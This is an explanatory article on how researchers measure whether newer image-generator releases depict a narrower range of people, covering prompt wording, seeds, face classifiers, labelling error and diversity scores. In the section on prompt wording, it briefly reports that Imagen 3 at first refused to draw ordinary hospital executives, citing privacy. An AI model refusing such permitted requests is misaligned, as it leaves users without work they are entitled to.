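# Do newer image generators depict a narrower range of people? How diversity is measured across model releases

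## Image generators, their releases and three meanings of diversity

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's generators, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Companies replace the models behind these services every few months, and each version that reaches users is called a release. A new release usually draws better than the last one and follows the prompt more closely, but it may also draw people who look more alike.

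One example is Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 release in a family of models that anyone can download. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) reports that people in user studies preferred XL's pictures in 36.93% of cases and those of its predecessor, version 2.1, in 6.71%. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), however, XL drew only one gender for eight of ten occupations, while the older version 1.5 did so for two.

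These results are compatible because preference tests judge individual pictures. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on the model of that name, describes the usual procedure, in which raters see two pictures side by side and choose the one they prefer. A rater who sees one convincing picture of a male engineer cannot tell whether the model's next fifty engineers would also be men.

### From noise to a picture

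Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which developers train to reverse the gradual addition of noise to an image, as Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, explain. During training, software takes a captioned picture and mixes in random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot. In the standard formulation,

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

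where *a* runs from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) down to nearly 0 (almost pure static). The network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the caption, and has to estimate the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error of that estimate. After enough captioned pictures, the network has absorbed what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, including who tends to be in them.

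Generation reverses this process, starting with a grid of random numbers that contains no picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network uses to estimate the noise in the grid. The program then removes part of that noise. Estimation and removal repeat, perhaps 30 times. In Stable Diffusion, the grid is a compressed form of the picture, and a decoder expands the finished grid into pixels.

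The prompt "a photo of a doctor" is underspecified because it doesn't state the doctor's gender, age or skin colour, so the model has to fill them in. The result depends on the model's training and on the starting noise, which depends on the random seed, a number that sets the computer's random number generator. With the same prompt, model and settings, the same seed gives the same picture. Changing the seed changes the noise, and quite possibly the doctor depicted. A prompt therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over pictures, and each seed produces one draw from it.

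Diversity is a property of a set of pictures, because a single picture of a man could come from a model that draws men half the time or from one that draws only men. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that 65% of 10,000 Stable Diffusion XL pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of a person" showed men. Luccioni and colleagues point out that generated people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, so such percentages describe how the figures look to a viewer or a classifier.

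Some current generators do not start from a grid of noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the ones before it. Randomness enters as the image is built instead of all at the start, but repeated requests still produce a distribution of images.

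### The release lines

| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | August and 20 October 2022 | First widely used open versions |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | New text encoder; filter against sexual content in the training data |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 26 July 2023 | Two text encoders; a network three times as large |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | A transformer in place of the earlier network design |
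| DALL·E 2 | 2022 | OpenAI's first widely used diffusion generator |
| DALL·E 3 | 2023 | Closer adherence to prompts; use from within ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o image generation | 25 March 2025 | Autoregressive generation inside the chat model |
| ChatGPT Images 1.5 | 16 December 2025 | More precise edits; up to four times the speed |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 21 April 2026 | A "thinking" mode with reasoning and web search |
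| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | Better likeness to people in reference photos; up to 50% less waiting |
| Imagen 2 and 3 | 2023 and 2024 | Diffusion models; version 3 handles long prompts better |
| Imagen 4 | 2025 | Finer detail and lettering |
| Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro | August and November 2025 | Image models on the base of Google's Gemini |
| Nano Banana 2 | 26 February 2026 | The speed of Google's lighter Gemini Flash models |
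| Nano Banana 2.1 | In Google Pics from 16 November 2026 | More realistic images; cleaner text |

XL was the biggest change among the early Stable Diffusion releases. According to Wu and colleagues, versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL came out within about nine months of one another. Over that time, the denoising network grew from about 860 million parameters to 2.6 billion. The text encoder and training data changed between 1.5 and 2.1 and again between 2.1 and XL, though the developer, Stability AI, did not disclose the details of XL's training data. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to attribute a difference in who appears in the pictures to any one cause.

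OpenAI and Google both moved from separate diffusion models to generators tied to their chat models. Since then, their announcements have mostly been about editing. For example, OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) promised edits that keep people's appearance consistent. Google released new versions quickly. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* dates the original Nano Banana to late August 2025 and the Pro version to that November, and Google's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026) announced the replacement three months later.

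Companies also withdraw old commercial models. OpenAI set 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL·E 2 and 3, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). After a withdrawal, outside researchers have to rely on the pictures and figures they already have. They can still run older versions of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran four versions, the oldest from 2022, on a consumer graphics card.

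### The model and the product around it

A product's name can stay the same while the model changes. Google Pics, an image editor, switched to Nano Banana 2.1 in November 2026, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. One model can also run in several products. Google's *Nano Banana 2* lists one model used in developer tools, the creative app Flow and the software that suggests pictures to advertisers.

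The product also adds its own steps around the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that refuse some requests before generation and a monitor that blocks some finished pictures. In thinking mode, the system also reasons about a basic prompt before producing the final image. Some products use prompt revision, the automatic rewriting of the user's request before generation. If that step turned "a doctor" into "a female doctor in her fifties", the people in the pictures would change even with the same image model.

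Luccioni and colleagues prefer to speak of text-to-image *systems* because many components shape the final image, and it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for a bias. Google likewise cautions that products containing Imagen 3 may perform differently from the configuration it tested. Comparing two commercial releases therefore often means comparing two whole products.

### Three questions about variety

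"Less diverse" can mean several things. One is a change in a model's default composition, which is the shares of genders, races, ages or skin tones it produces when the prompt doesn't specify them. Each attribute has to be measured separately, because one can change while another stays about the same. Gupta and Brown pooled 2,000 pictures per model across 20 occupations and found that the male share fell from 81.0% in Stable Diffusion XL to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the share of people their classifier labelled white barely changed, from 60.7% to 62.0%.

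A pooled share can hide low within-prompt variety, which is how much the people differ across repeated pictures from one prompt. If a model draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, its default composition over equal numbers of both prompts is 50:50, yet nobody who asks for a nurse will ever see a man. When Google evaluated Imagen 3, it noted that a prompt set with as many feminine-leaning as masculine-leaning stereotypes can reward a biased model, so it also counted the prompts for which every picture fell into a single category. For gender, the share of such prompts dropped from 50.0% in Imagen 2 to 15.5% in Imagen 3, while the pooled masculine share only fell from 67.3% to 62.5%.

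On age, the release improved within-prompt variety but not default composition. The share of prompts with only one age group fell from 36.2% to 25.9%, so more prompts gave a mixture of ages. Across all prompts, however, the share of people who looked under 30 rose from 55.6% to 58.2%, a little further from an even split. That rise is small and Google gives no margin of error for it, so I would not treat it as proof of a worse default.

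Some prompts name a group, such as "a person who is Native American". For these prompts, flattening means depicting members of the group as more alike than they are, or more alike than an earlier release did. A model can do this even if its output includes every group. Wilson and colleagues measured flattening in skin tone, using colour difference (ΔE), which measures how different two colours look to a person. Below about 5, people can barely tell two skin tones apart. For seven prompts naming racial or ethnic groups, the average difference from each set's mean skin tone was 7.18 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.92 in 2.1 and 5.04 in XL. By this measure, XL flattened the groups but 2.1 did not.

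In the same study, one release improved on one measure and got worse on another. For a plain prompt asking for "a person", average skin lightness (on a scale where 100 is white) fell from 66.8 in version 1.5 to 58.3 in XL, which is progress if the concern is light skin as the default. But the colour difference within the set also fell, from 7.98 to 4.79, meaning that the people's skin tones became more alike.

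### Representative of what?

Diversity is how much the people in a set of pictures differ from one another. Representativeness is how closely the set matches a chosen reference distribution, and a diverse set can be very unrepresentative. Wilson and colleagues recount that Google suspended image generation in its Gemini chatbot in 2024 after it produced German soldiers of 1943 with dark skin, pictures that were varied but historically wrong. OpenAI tests for this kind of error with prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the desired amount of demographic variation is zero.

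For ordinary prompts the right reference is less obvious. In Gupta and Brown's test, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 42% of its nurses as men, which is close to an equal split but far from the US workforce, where 13% of registered nurses are men. The same model drew every construction worker as a man, which is the most uneven result possible but only four points from the workforce figure of 96%.

The choice of reference can even decide whether a release improved. Version 1.5 had drawn 35% of nurses as men. Measured against equal shares, the gap narrowed from 15 points to 8 by version 3 Medium; measured against the workforce, it widened from 22 points to 29. (With 100 pictures behind each figure, the shift itself could be chance, but the arithmetic would be the same for a larger sample.)

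Equal shares for each group suit someone who wants pictures to show that anybody can hold any job, which is close to Google's wish for images reflecting that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". For race, though, the target depends on the evaluator's categories. OpenAI uses seven, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, so equal shares would make 43% of people Asian in the broad sense. Gupta and Brown's classifier uses six, of which only Asian and Indian fall under that broad sense, so equal shares would make it 33%.

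Workforce statistics suit someone who wants an accurate picture of who does a job now, including any segregation in the job market. Using them requires matching a word to an official category, which is sometimes a guess. A "cleaner", for example, could be a janitor (29% female in the US figures) or a housekeeper (89%). The figures also describe only one country. A generator with users everywhere might reasonably aim to match the world's population instead, and the "photo of a person" set from XL is far from doing so. Only 3% of the people in it looked Asian and 5% Indian, while roughly three in five people live in Asia. But world population would be a poor standard for a Norwegian school that wants pictures of its own town.

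Researchers can also compare a model with its own training data to find out whether it has exaggerated a skew it inherited. The XL study could only approximate this comparison. It used 88,714 pictures from LAION-5B, the web collection that supplied the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Men and women appeared equally often in those pictures, while XL's output was 65% men. But Stability AI has not disclosed which pictures XL learned from, so the model may have either added the skew or inherited it.

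OpenAI says its figures do not imply a single "correct" balance, and the XL study proposes letting users specify the distribution they want. OpenAI eventually wants output to depend more on the user's location. Such a generator would by default depict a different mix of people in Lagos than in Oslo, so a test run from one city would no longer describe the whole release.

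## Generating and labelling comparable pictures from each release

An audit is a systematic test of a model's output. To audit two releases, researchers choose prompts, fix the settings, generate pictures, look for a face in each one, label the person, and discard the pictures that nobody can label. Any of these steps can make one release look less varied than the other when the two are equally varied.

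### Choosing the words

The simplest design uses one template, a sentence with a gap for the occupation. Wu and colleagues put ten occupations and ten descriptions, such as "poor person", into a single template and generated 50 pictures per prompt from each release. Their text gives the template as "a photo of the face of", but their results tables give it as "a photo of", so it is unclear which wording they used. Gupta and Brown used five templates with 20 pictures each. They asked for a photo, a professional photograph of the person at work, a realistic image in a workplace, "a person working as" the occupation, and a headshot.

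Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change who appears in the pictures. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures. The prompts all began "A photo with the face of" and differed only in the ending. Women made up 54.8% of the pictures for "a person", 26.2% for "a human being", 22.6% for "one person" and 18.6% for "an individual". If a researcher tested an old release with "a person" and a new one with "one person", the share of women would seem to fall by more than half even if the two models were identical.

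The same prompt can work differently in two releases, since the text encoder often changes between them. Gupta and Brown measured how much the wording of a prompt changed the gender share. For each occupation, they calculated the standard deviation of the percentage of men across the five templates, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. This averaged 9.6 points across occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.0 in both 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 in 3 Medium.

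Part of that spread is chance. With only 20 pictures per template, a model that drew men 80% of the time, whatever the wording, would still show a standard deviation of eight or nine points. Chance should contribute about equally to both figures, because the average distance from a 50:50 split was almost the same in the two releases. The rise from 9.6 to 13.3 is therefore more informative than either figure alone, but Gupta and Brown give no margin of error for it.

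Using several templates makes an audit less dependent on any one of them. If the five templates are a fair sample of the ways people might ask, and the standard deviation across them is 13.3 points, their average is uncertain by about 6 points per occupation, compared with about 13 for a single template.

Some changes of wording make little difference. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated portraits of people showing different emotions and found similar mixes of people for near-synonyms such as "sad" and "unhappy". Chinese models showed the same pattern with Chinese prompts. But it's hard to know in advance which changes are harmless.

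Researchers often pick a template because it gives clean pictures. Luccioni and colleagues tried "Photo of", "Portrait of" and others before settling on "Photo portrait of", which gave the most realistic results. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used "a photo of one real person" to avoid crowds and stick figures. Given what Teo and colleagues found for "one person", that wording may have shifted the gender share too. Such a shift doesn't bias a comparison between releases if it is the same in each one, but researchers can't check that with a single template.

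Sometimes a model refuses the standard prompt. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial generators in October 2024. Google's Imagen 3 at first refused to draw hospital executives, citing privacy, so the researchers added "generate the image" to its prompt but not to the other two. It is safer to add the extra words to every model's prompt, even if they seem harmless.

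### Matched settings, default settings and seeds

Gupta and Brown ran all four Stable Diffusion versions with 30 denoising steps, a guidance value of 7.5 (guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture) and a size of 512 by 512 pixels, so differences between releases can't come from different values of these settings. Wei and colleagues left each of their eight models on its default settings, which shows what users get if they change nothing. But a difference between two releases might then come mostly from a new guidance value rather than the new network.

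Matched settings can suit one release and handicap another. Stable Diffusion XL normally produces pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and at 512 by 512 it tends to crop or distort its subjects. That could change who appears, or only make the faces harder for a classifier to read. XL had the highest share of men of the four versions, and the small size may have contributed.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is also built for 1024 by 1024, but it had the lowest share of men at 512. This is some evidence that small pictures don't push every model towards men, though they may still have affected XL. Running XL again at its normal size, with the same prompts and classifier, would show whether they did. Gupta and Brown describe their runs as using "default settings", but 512 is not XL's default size.

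The best design is probably to generate pictures both with matched settings and with each release's own defaults. If a release looks narrower in both cases, the settings are unlikely to be the explanation. The result still won't cover every user. Many Stable Diffusion users add a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid such as "blurry" or "bad anatomy", and Gupta and Brown note that this can change who appears.

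They also used the same 20 random seeds for every release. Within a single model, reusing seeds makes some pictures partly match. When Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion two slightly different prompts with the same seeds, some pairs of pictures kept the same pose while the person's gender changed.

The same seed does not produce matching pictures across releases, because each network has learned its own way of turning the seed's random numbers into a picture. A seed that produces an older man in version 1.5 might produce a young woman in XL. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also starts from a grid with 16 layers of random numbers, while the earlier versions use 4. Researchers should therefore treat the pictures from two releases as separate samples, not as before-and-after pairs.

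Reusing seeds also has a drawback. A seed that tends to produce a man may do so for pilots, judges and librarians, so 2,000 pictures from 20 seeds can provide less information than 2,000 pictures that each have their own seed.

### Models that nobody can run any more

None of this helps with a withdrawn commercial model such as DALL·E 2, for which only saved pictures remain. Luccioni and colleagues published theirs, which cover 146 professions. A researcher today could run the same prompts on a current OpenAI model, mix the two sets and label them together. That would remove differences in labelling, but the researcher couldn't try a second template on DALL·E 2, generate more pictures or change a setting. The researcher therefore couldn't check whether "Photo portrait of" produced an unusual mix of people in that model.

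Comparing releases is harder when only percentages are available for the older model. Gisselbaek and colleagues sorted race into seven categories but, because some groups were so small, merged them into white and non-white for the analysis. Someone with only the published figures could not tell whether a later model drew fewer Black or fewer Asian executives. They also couldn't check whether their own reviewers would have labelled the old pictures the same way.

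The date of each picture also matters. When Google brought image generation back to Gemini in August 2024, it used Imagen 3, so "a picture from Gemini in 2024" could come from before or after the change. Anyone who wants to compare today's commercial models with those of 2028 should save original files from more than one prompt template now, with the exact prompts, dates and settings.

### Pictures without a usable face

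Pictures generated for a prompt such as "a firefighter" don't always show a face. Lyu and colleagues generated 6,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. On average, people could not tell the gender in 12.48% of them. Some pictures showed several people, nobody, or a person from behind.

A classifier may still label pictures in which no face is detected. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a free software library that combines face detectors with classifiers for age, gender and race. By default, the library stops with an error when it finds no face, but Gupta and Brown turned that check off. DeepFace then treats the whole picture as a face, gives the detection a confidence of zero and labels the picture, so it would classify an empty workshop as a man or a woman.

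Gupta and Brown report that all 8,100 of their pictures "had faces detected". With this setting every picture returns a result, so the statement means little unless they also looked at the confidence scores, which they don't mention. The rate in Lyu and colleagues' test, which included two of the same models, suggests that at least some of the pictures had no usable face. (That test also asked for people in various places and activities, so its rate may be higher.)

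Software that assigns a gender to pictures with no visible face can create a false trend. Suppose 30% of the visible people are women in both releases, but 2% of the old pictures and 12% of the new ones show no face, and the software labels all of those as men. The measured share of women then falls from 29.4% to 26.4%.

The choice of face detector matters too. DeepFace's documentation recommends two slower detectors, RetinaFace and MTCNN, for accuracy, but DeepFace uses a faster one by default. Gupta and Brown don't say which one they used.

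Discarding pictures without a detectable face is better than labelling them, but it can also distort the result. Wei and colleagues discarded and replaced such pictures until they had 1,000 faces for each model and emotion. They discarded pictures of fearful people most often, because several models drew them with both hands over the face. The final set therefore includes only people whose faces the software could find. If a new release drew women in wider scenes and men in close-up, this procedure would remove more of the women.

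Wu and colleagues discarded pictures when their labellers could not agree on gender (105 pictures, or 3.5%) or race (201 pictures, or 6.7%). These totals cover all three releases together. If all 201 had come from one release, it would have lost a fifth of its pictures. The people whose race is hardest to agree on are also probably those who look least like a standard example of any group. A model that draws more of them is arguably more varied, and discarding those pictures hides the added variety.

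Lyu and colleagues tested a filter that uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to drop any picture where the score for the likelier gender is below 90%. The filter wrongly removed 80.9% of the clear pictures and overestimated Dreamlike's gender bias by 26.95%. The best method they found used a face detector to remove unusable pictures, then used CLIP to label gender. Its bias estimates came within 0.47% to 1.23% of those from labelling by hand.

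A sensible audit would report how many pictures it discarded from each release and recalculate the result twice, counting all the discarded pictures as women and then all as men. If the trend appears both times, the discards didn't cause it.

### How reliable are the labels?

Most audits use face classifiers, networks that learned from labelled photographs of real people. The program crops the face, the network scores each category, and the highest score becomes the label. FairFace labels gender, age group and seven racial groups. DeepFace has six racial groups because it doesn't separate East from Southeast Asian. MiVOLO estimates age and gender, and can use the body as well as the face.

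Gender is the easiest of these. In Wu and colleagues' audit, FairFace and MiVOLO agreed on 91.88% of the pictures. Two classifiers would agree fairly often by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For gender it was 0.83.

For race, FairFace and DeepFace agreed on only 55.75% of the pictures, with a kappa of 0.41. Given these figures, random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 25% of the time. Two human annotators then labelled the pictures on which the classifiers differed, about 44% of the total, and a majority vote decided each label. The race results therefore depend heavily on those two people's judgment.

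Results from a later test look much better. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked classifiers on pictures from two recent models, where the intended race and gender of each person were known. FairFace was right about race 95–96% of the time and about gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace was right about race 88% of the time and about gender 93% of the time. Agreement on race between DeepFace, FairFace and CLIP was 0.94 on a scale similar to kappa.

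The difference from 0.41 probably has two causes. The newer test used four racial categories and left out Middle Eastern and Latino, which classifiers often confuse with other groups. Also, a model asked for a Black woman will usually draw someone who is easy to recognise as one, while a plain request for "a taxi driver" can produce a face that doesn't clearly fit any category. High accuracy on pictures from prompts that name a group therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on pictures from plain prompts, which audits of default composition use.

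People also struggle with some of these categories. When Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to label faces, the participants identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The researchers therefore merged those three groups into "Others". This makes the labels more reliable but hides some changes. For example, if a release replaced all its Indian faces with Latino ones, the label counts would stay the same.

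Age is even harder to label. On real photographs, FairFace identified the correct age group 73% of the time across three test sets, though most of its errors were in a neighbouring group. In Gisselbaek and colleagues' study, two human reviewers judged only whether each executive looked over 40, yet they disagreed on 18.8% of the pictures (kappa 0.605). Kappa was 0.670 for race and 0.998 for gender. On gender, they disagreed about one picture out of 1,200.

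The rate of disagreement also differed by model, which is a bigger problem for comparisons. The reviewers disagreed about race in 22.8% of the Midjourney pictures and about 11% of the others. They disagreed about age in 27.8% of the Imagen pictures and about 14% of the others. If some models produce more ambiguous people than others, successive releases of one model may also differ in this way.

### When the errors change with the release

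A classifier will usually still get the direction of a change right if it makes the same mistakes on both releases, but it can show a trend that doesn't exist if its mistakes differ between them.

Suppose women are 30% of the people in the pictures from both releases. In the old release, the classifier labels 5% of the women as men, so the measured share of women is 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%. The new release draws people in a different style, and the classifier labels 20% of the women as men, so the measured share is 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%. The measured share falls by 4.5 points only because the classifier's error rate rose.

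Teo and colleagues give the general formula, which also allows for men labelled as women:

measured share of women = true share × *h* + (1 − true share) × *f*,

where *h* is the fraction of women whom the classifier labels correctly and *f* is the fraction of men whom it labels as women. If both are known, the formula can be turned round:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

In a test of this correction on StyleGAN2, an older face generator, the share of women was 64.2% according to hand labels. A classifier with *h* = 0.801 and *f* = 0.081 measured 53.2%, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.6%.

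The correction works across releases only if it uses each release's own error rates. In the example above, using the old release's 5% for both would raise the new figure only from 24% to 25.3%, leaving most of the false drop. So people have to label a sample from every release by hand, ideally with the pictures mixed together and without knowing which release each came from.

Error rates can change between releases. Wu and colleagues trained a detector of AI-generated pictures on examples from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It caught 98.4% of that version's pictures but only 36.7% of Stable Diffusion XL's. This case is extreme because the detector learned features specific to one release, whereas face classifiers learn from real photographs. But it shows that good results on one release are weak evidence of good results on the next.

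Gupta and Brown checked some of their labels by hand. One of them looked at 50 random pictures and agreed with DeepFace's gender label on 48. With so few pictures, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The sample also had only about a dozen pictures per release, far too few to tell whether the error rate changed between releases.

DeepFace may have made more mistakes than this check suggests. Wu and colleagues found that every nurse in versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL was a woman, while Gupta and Brown found that 35%, 41% and 40% of nurses in those versions were men. But the two studies nearly agree on firefighters, with at least 94% men in every version.

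The templates might explain some of the gap for nurses, but one of Gupta and Brown's five templates, "a photo of a nurse", was very close to the one Wu and colleagues used. If it produced no men in version 1.5, the other four would have had to average 44% men. A classifier that labels many women as men would be a simpler explanation, since it would distort the figures for nurses and barely affect those for firefighters.

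Mislabelling may not be the whole explanation, though. DeepFace got the gender right 93% of the time in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. If half of the people in that test were women and every error was a woman labelled as a man, DeepFace would mislabel about 14% of women, so it would label about 14% of an all-female set of nurses as men. That would explain only part of the 35% to 41% that Gupta and Brown found, unless DeepFace did worse on their pictures. Relabelling the nurse pictures with FairFace would be an easy way to check.

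Gupta and Brown reply to doubts about their classifier that it labelled 76.4% of all the people in their pictures as men, too far from half for plausible errors to explain. This argument holds up, because even if DeepFace mislabelled 40% of the women, enough to explain nearly all the nurses labelled as men, women would still be only about 39% of the people. But classifier error could still explain some differences between releases. The share of men rose by 3.7 points from version 2.1 to XL, less than the false change in the worked example. The drop of 10.9 points from XL to 3 Medium is harder to attribute to such error.

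Their race figures are less reliable, because the hand check covered only gender. The share of people labelled white rose by 1.3 percentage points from XL to 3 Medium, but two classifiers can disagree on 44% of pictures, so such a small rise is almost no evidence of a real change.

### Are these the right categories?

Some researchers object to the categories themselves. Luccioni and colleagues argue that nobody can determine a person's gender or race from their face, because both depend partly on how people identify. A classifier that only offers "man" and "woman" also cannot label anyone as non-binary. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that automated audits typically use two genders and aim for equal shares without a good justification for that target.

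Wei and colleagues answer that "male" in their results means only a face with features that viewers commonly read as male. They similarly defend racial categories as a tool for detecting broad patterns. Wu and colleagues also considered skin colour, which is easier to compute, but note that it changes with lighting and varies widely within each group.

Luccioni and colleagues avoided labelling individuals. They wrote 68 prompts that combined words for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person", and generated 2,040 pictures. A model that answers questions about images turned each picture into a list of numbers describing the person's appearance. An algorithm then sorted the pictures into 24 clusters of similar-looking people. To test an image generator, they used it to make pictures of people in different professions and counted how many fell into each cluster.

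Clustering allows for people who don't fit a standard category, and it can pick up combinations of gender and ethnicity. It still relies on categories, because the clusters come from prompts that name groups, and someone has to look at a cluster to say who is in it. Comparisons across releases could also be misleading. If a new model has a noticeably different style, its pictures might move to another cluster because of the lighting or sharpness, even if the people look the same.

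Simple categories are probably good enough to catch large changes between releases, such as a model that stops drawing women as engineers. They are much worse at catching new kinds of variety. If the next release started to draw androgynous people, a two-gender classifier would label each of them a man or a woman, and the audit might show no change.

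## Scores for variety, and tests for a change between releases

Labelling gives an auditor counts, such as 30 women and 70 men among 100 pictures of doctors. A diversity score reduces the counts to one number per release. One score can change between releases while another stays the same.

Suppose an old release draws women in 30% of its pictures of doctors and 70% of its pictures of nurses, while a new release draws 5% and 95%. With equal numbers of pictures for the two prompts, the usual scores come out as follows:

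| Score | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Women, both prompts pooled | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Average within-prompt entropy | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Mean absolute deviation, averaged over prompts | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Chance that 20 pictures of doctors include both genders | over 99% | 64% |

A request for a doctor used to produce a picture of a woman almost one time in three and now does so one time in twenty, but an auditor who pooled the pictures would report no change.

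### Scores that count categories

Mean absolute deviation measures how far the shares are from equal:

mean absolute deviation = (1/N) × Σ |share of category i − 1/N|,

where N is the number of categories. For doctors in the old release, this is (|0.30 − 0.50| + |0.70 − 0.50|) / 2 = 0.20. *DALL-Eval* (2022) used the score for gender and for ten skin tones, and *BAFIS* (2026), a test of occupational bias with English and German prompts, still uses it.

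The score is 0 when all categories have equal shares, but its maximum depends on the number of categories. Wu and colleagues give the maximum as (2/N)(1 − 1/N), which is 0.5 for two genders and 0.278 for six races. A score of 0.25 is therefore halfway to the maximum for gender but close to it for race. *TIBET* (2023) puts different attributes on one scale by dividing by the maximum and taking the square root.

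*TIBET* uses this version partly because it was less sensitive to labelling mistakes. When 18% of the labels were wrong, the score changed by 13%, compared with 29% for the standard deviation. The square root may explain much of that advantage, since it roughly halves any modest percentage change, including one caused by a real difference in variety.

Mean absolute deviation doesn't show which group dominates. For "emotional person", Wu and colleagues found 87.2% women in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81.5% men in version 2.1, but the score only moved from 0.372 to 0.315. On the score alone this looks like a slight improvement, when in fact the stereotype had reversed. Auditors should publish the shares as well as the score. (The shares also expose slips. Wu and colleagues list 0.237 for "person stealing" in XL, where 91.9% of the people were men. The correct value is 0.419, and their average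 agrees with it.)

With more than two categories, mean absolute deviation can also stay the same when the shares become more unequal. Suppose a model that can draw six racial groups draws half its people white and half Black, and its successor draws 80% white and 20% Black. The mean absolute deviation is 0.222 for both, because both groups still have more than an equal share and the other four still have none.

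Entropy does register that change. Scaled from 0 to 1, it is

entropy = −Σ share × log(share) / log N,

and a category with no pictures adds nothing to the sum. In the example with six races, it falls from 0.39 to 0.28. It also responds most strongly when a group is close to disappearing. For two genders, a fall in women's share from 50% to 40% lowers entropy by only 0.03, while a fall from 10% to 0% lowers it by 0.47. Mean absolute deviation rises by 0.10 in both cases. Entropy is therefore better for noticing that a release has stopped drawing some group, and worse for noticing a moderate drift away from equal shares. Like mean absolute deviation, it gives the same value for 90% men as for 90% women.

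Both scores understate variety when there are few pictures. A model that drew men and women equally often would rarely produce exactly ten of each in 20 pictures, so its measured mean absolute deviation would average about 0.09 instead of 0. With seven racial groups and 20 pictures, a perfectly even model would have a measured entropy of about 0.92 instead of 1. An auditor who took 20 pictures per prompt from the old release and 100 from the new one could therefore mistake the effect of the larger sample for an improvement in the model.

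OpenAI also reports the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, which is the share of prompts that produce more than one value of an attribute in 20 tries. Google's count of prompts with only one category, which it used for Imagen 3, is the same idea in reverse. If a model draws women with probability *p*, the chance that *n* pictures include both genders is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the new release, 95% of pictures of doctors show men, so the chance that all 20 pictures show men is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the score is the remaining 64%. The score ranges from 0 to 100% and is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the number of pictures per prompt. With 100 pictures, both releases would score over 99%.

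It is also very sensitive to labelling errors. If a model drew only male doctors and the classifier labelled 5% of them as women, the score would again be 64%. So auditors should check by hand any prompt where a single picture changed the score a lot.

The last category score is the gap from workforce statistics, which is the share of women in the pictures minus their share in the job. It runs from −100 to 100 percentage points, and a negative score means the pictures show too few women. But gaps in opposite directions offset each other when auditors average them. Suppose women are 40% of doctors and 87% of nurses. The old release's gaps are −10 and −17 points, and the new one's are −35 and +8. Both releases average −13.5 points, but the average size of the gap, ignoring the sign, rises from 13.5 to 21.5.

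Gupta and Brown average the signed gaps between women's share of the images and their share of the workforce, which gives −31.2 points for Stable Diffusion XL. Across the 20 occupations, women average about 50% of the workforce and 19% of the people in XL's images, so this figure only restates the pooled share. Gupta and Brown's stereotype score adds information because it measures how far each occupation's male share is from 50% in either direction, so opposite skews can't cancel.

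### Why pooled entropy can stay the same

The disagreement between pooled and within-prompt entropy follows from a general rule:

pooled entropy = average within-prompt entropy + information the prompt carries about the attribute.

To see why, pick one picture at random and consider its gender G and its prompt T. Write H for entropy and H(G | T) for the uncertainty about gender that remains once the prompt is known. The total uncertainty about both is the same whichever one you learn first, so

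H(G) + H(T | G) = H(T) + H(G | T),

and therefore

H(G) = H(G | T) + [H(T) − H(T | G)].

The bracketed term is the mutual information between the prompt and a person's gender, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is never negative, so average within-prompt entropy can't exceed pooled entropy.

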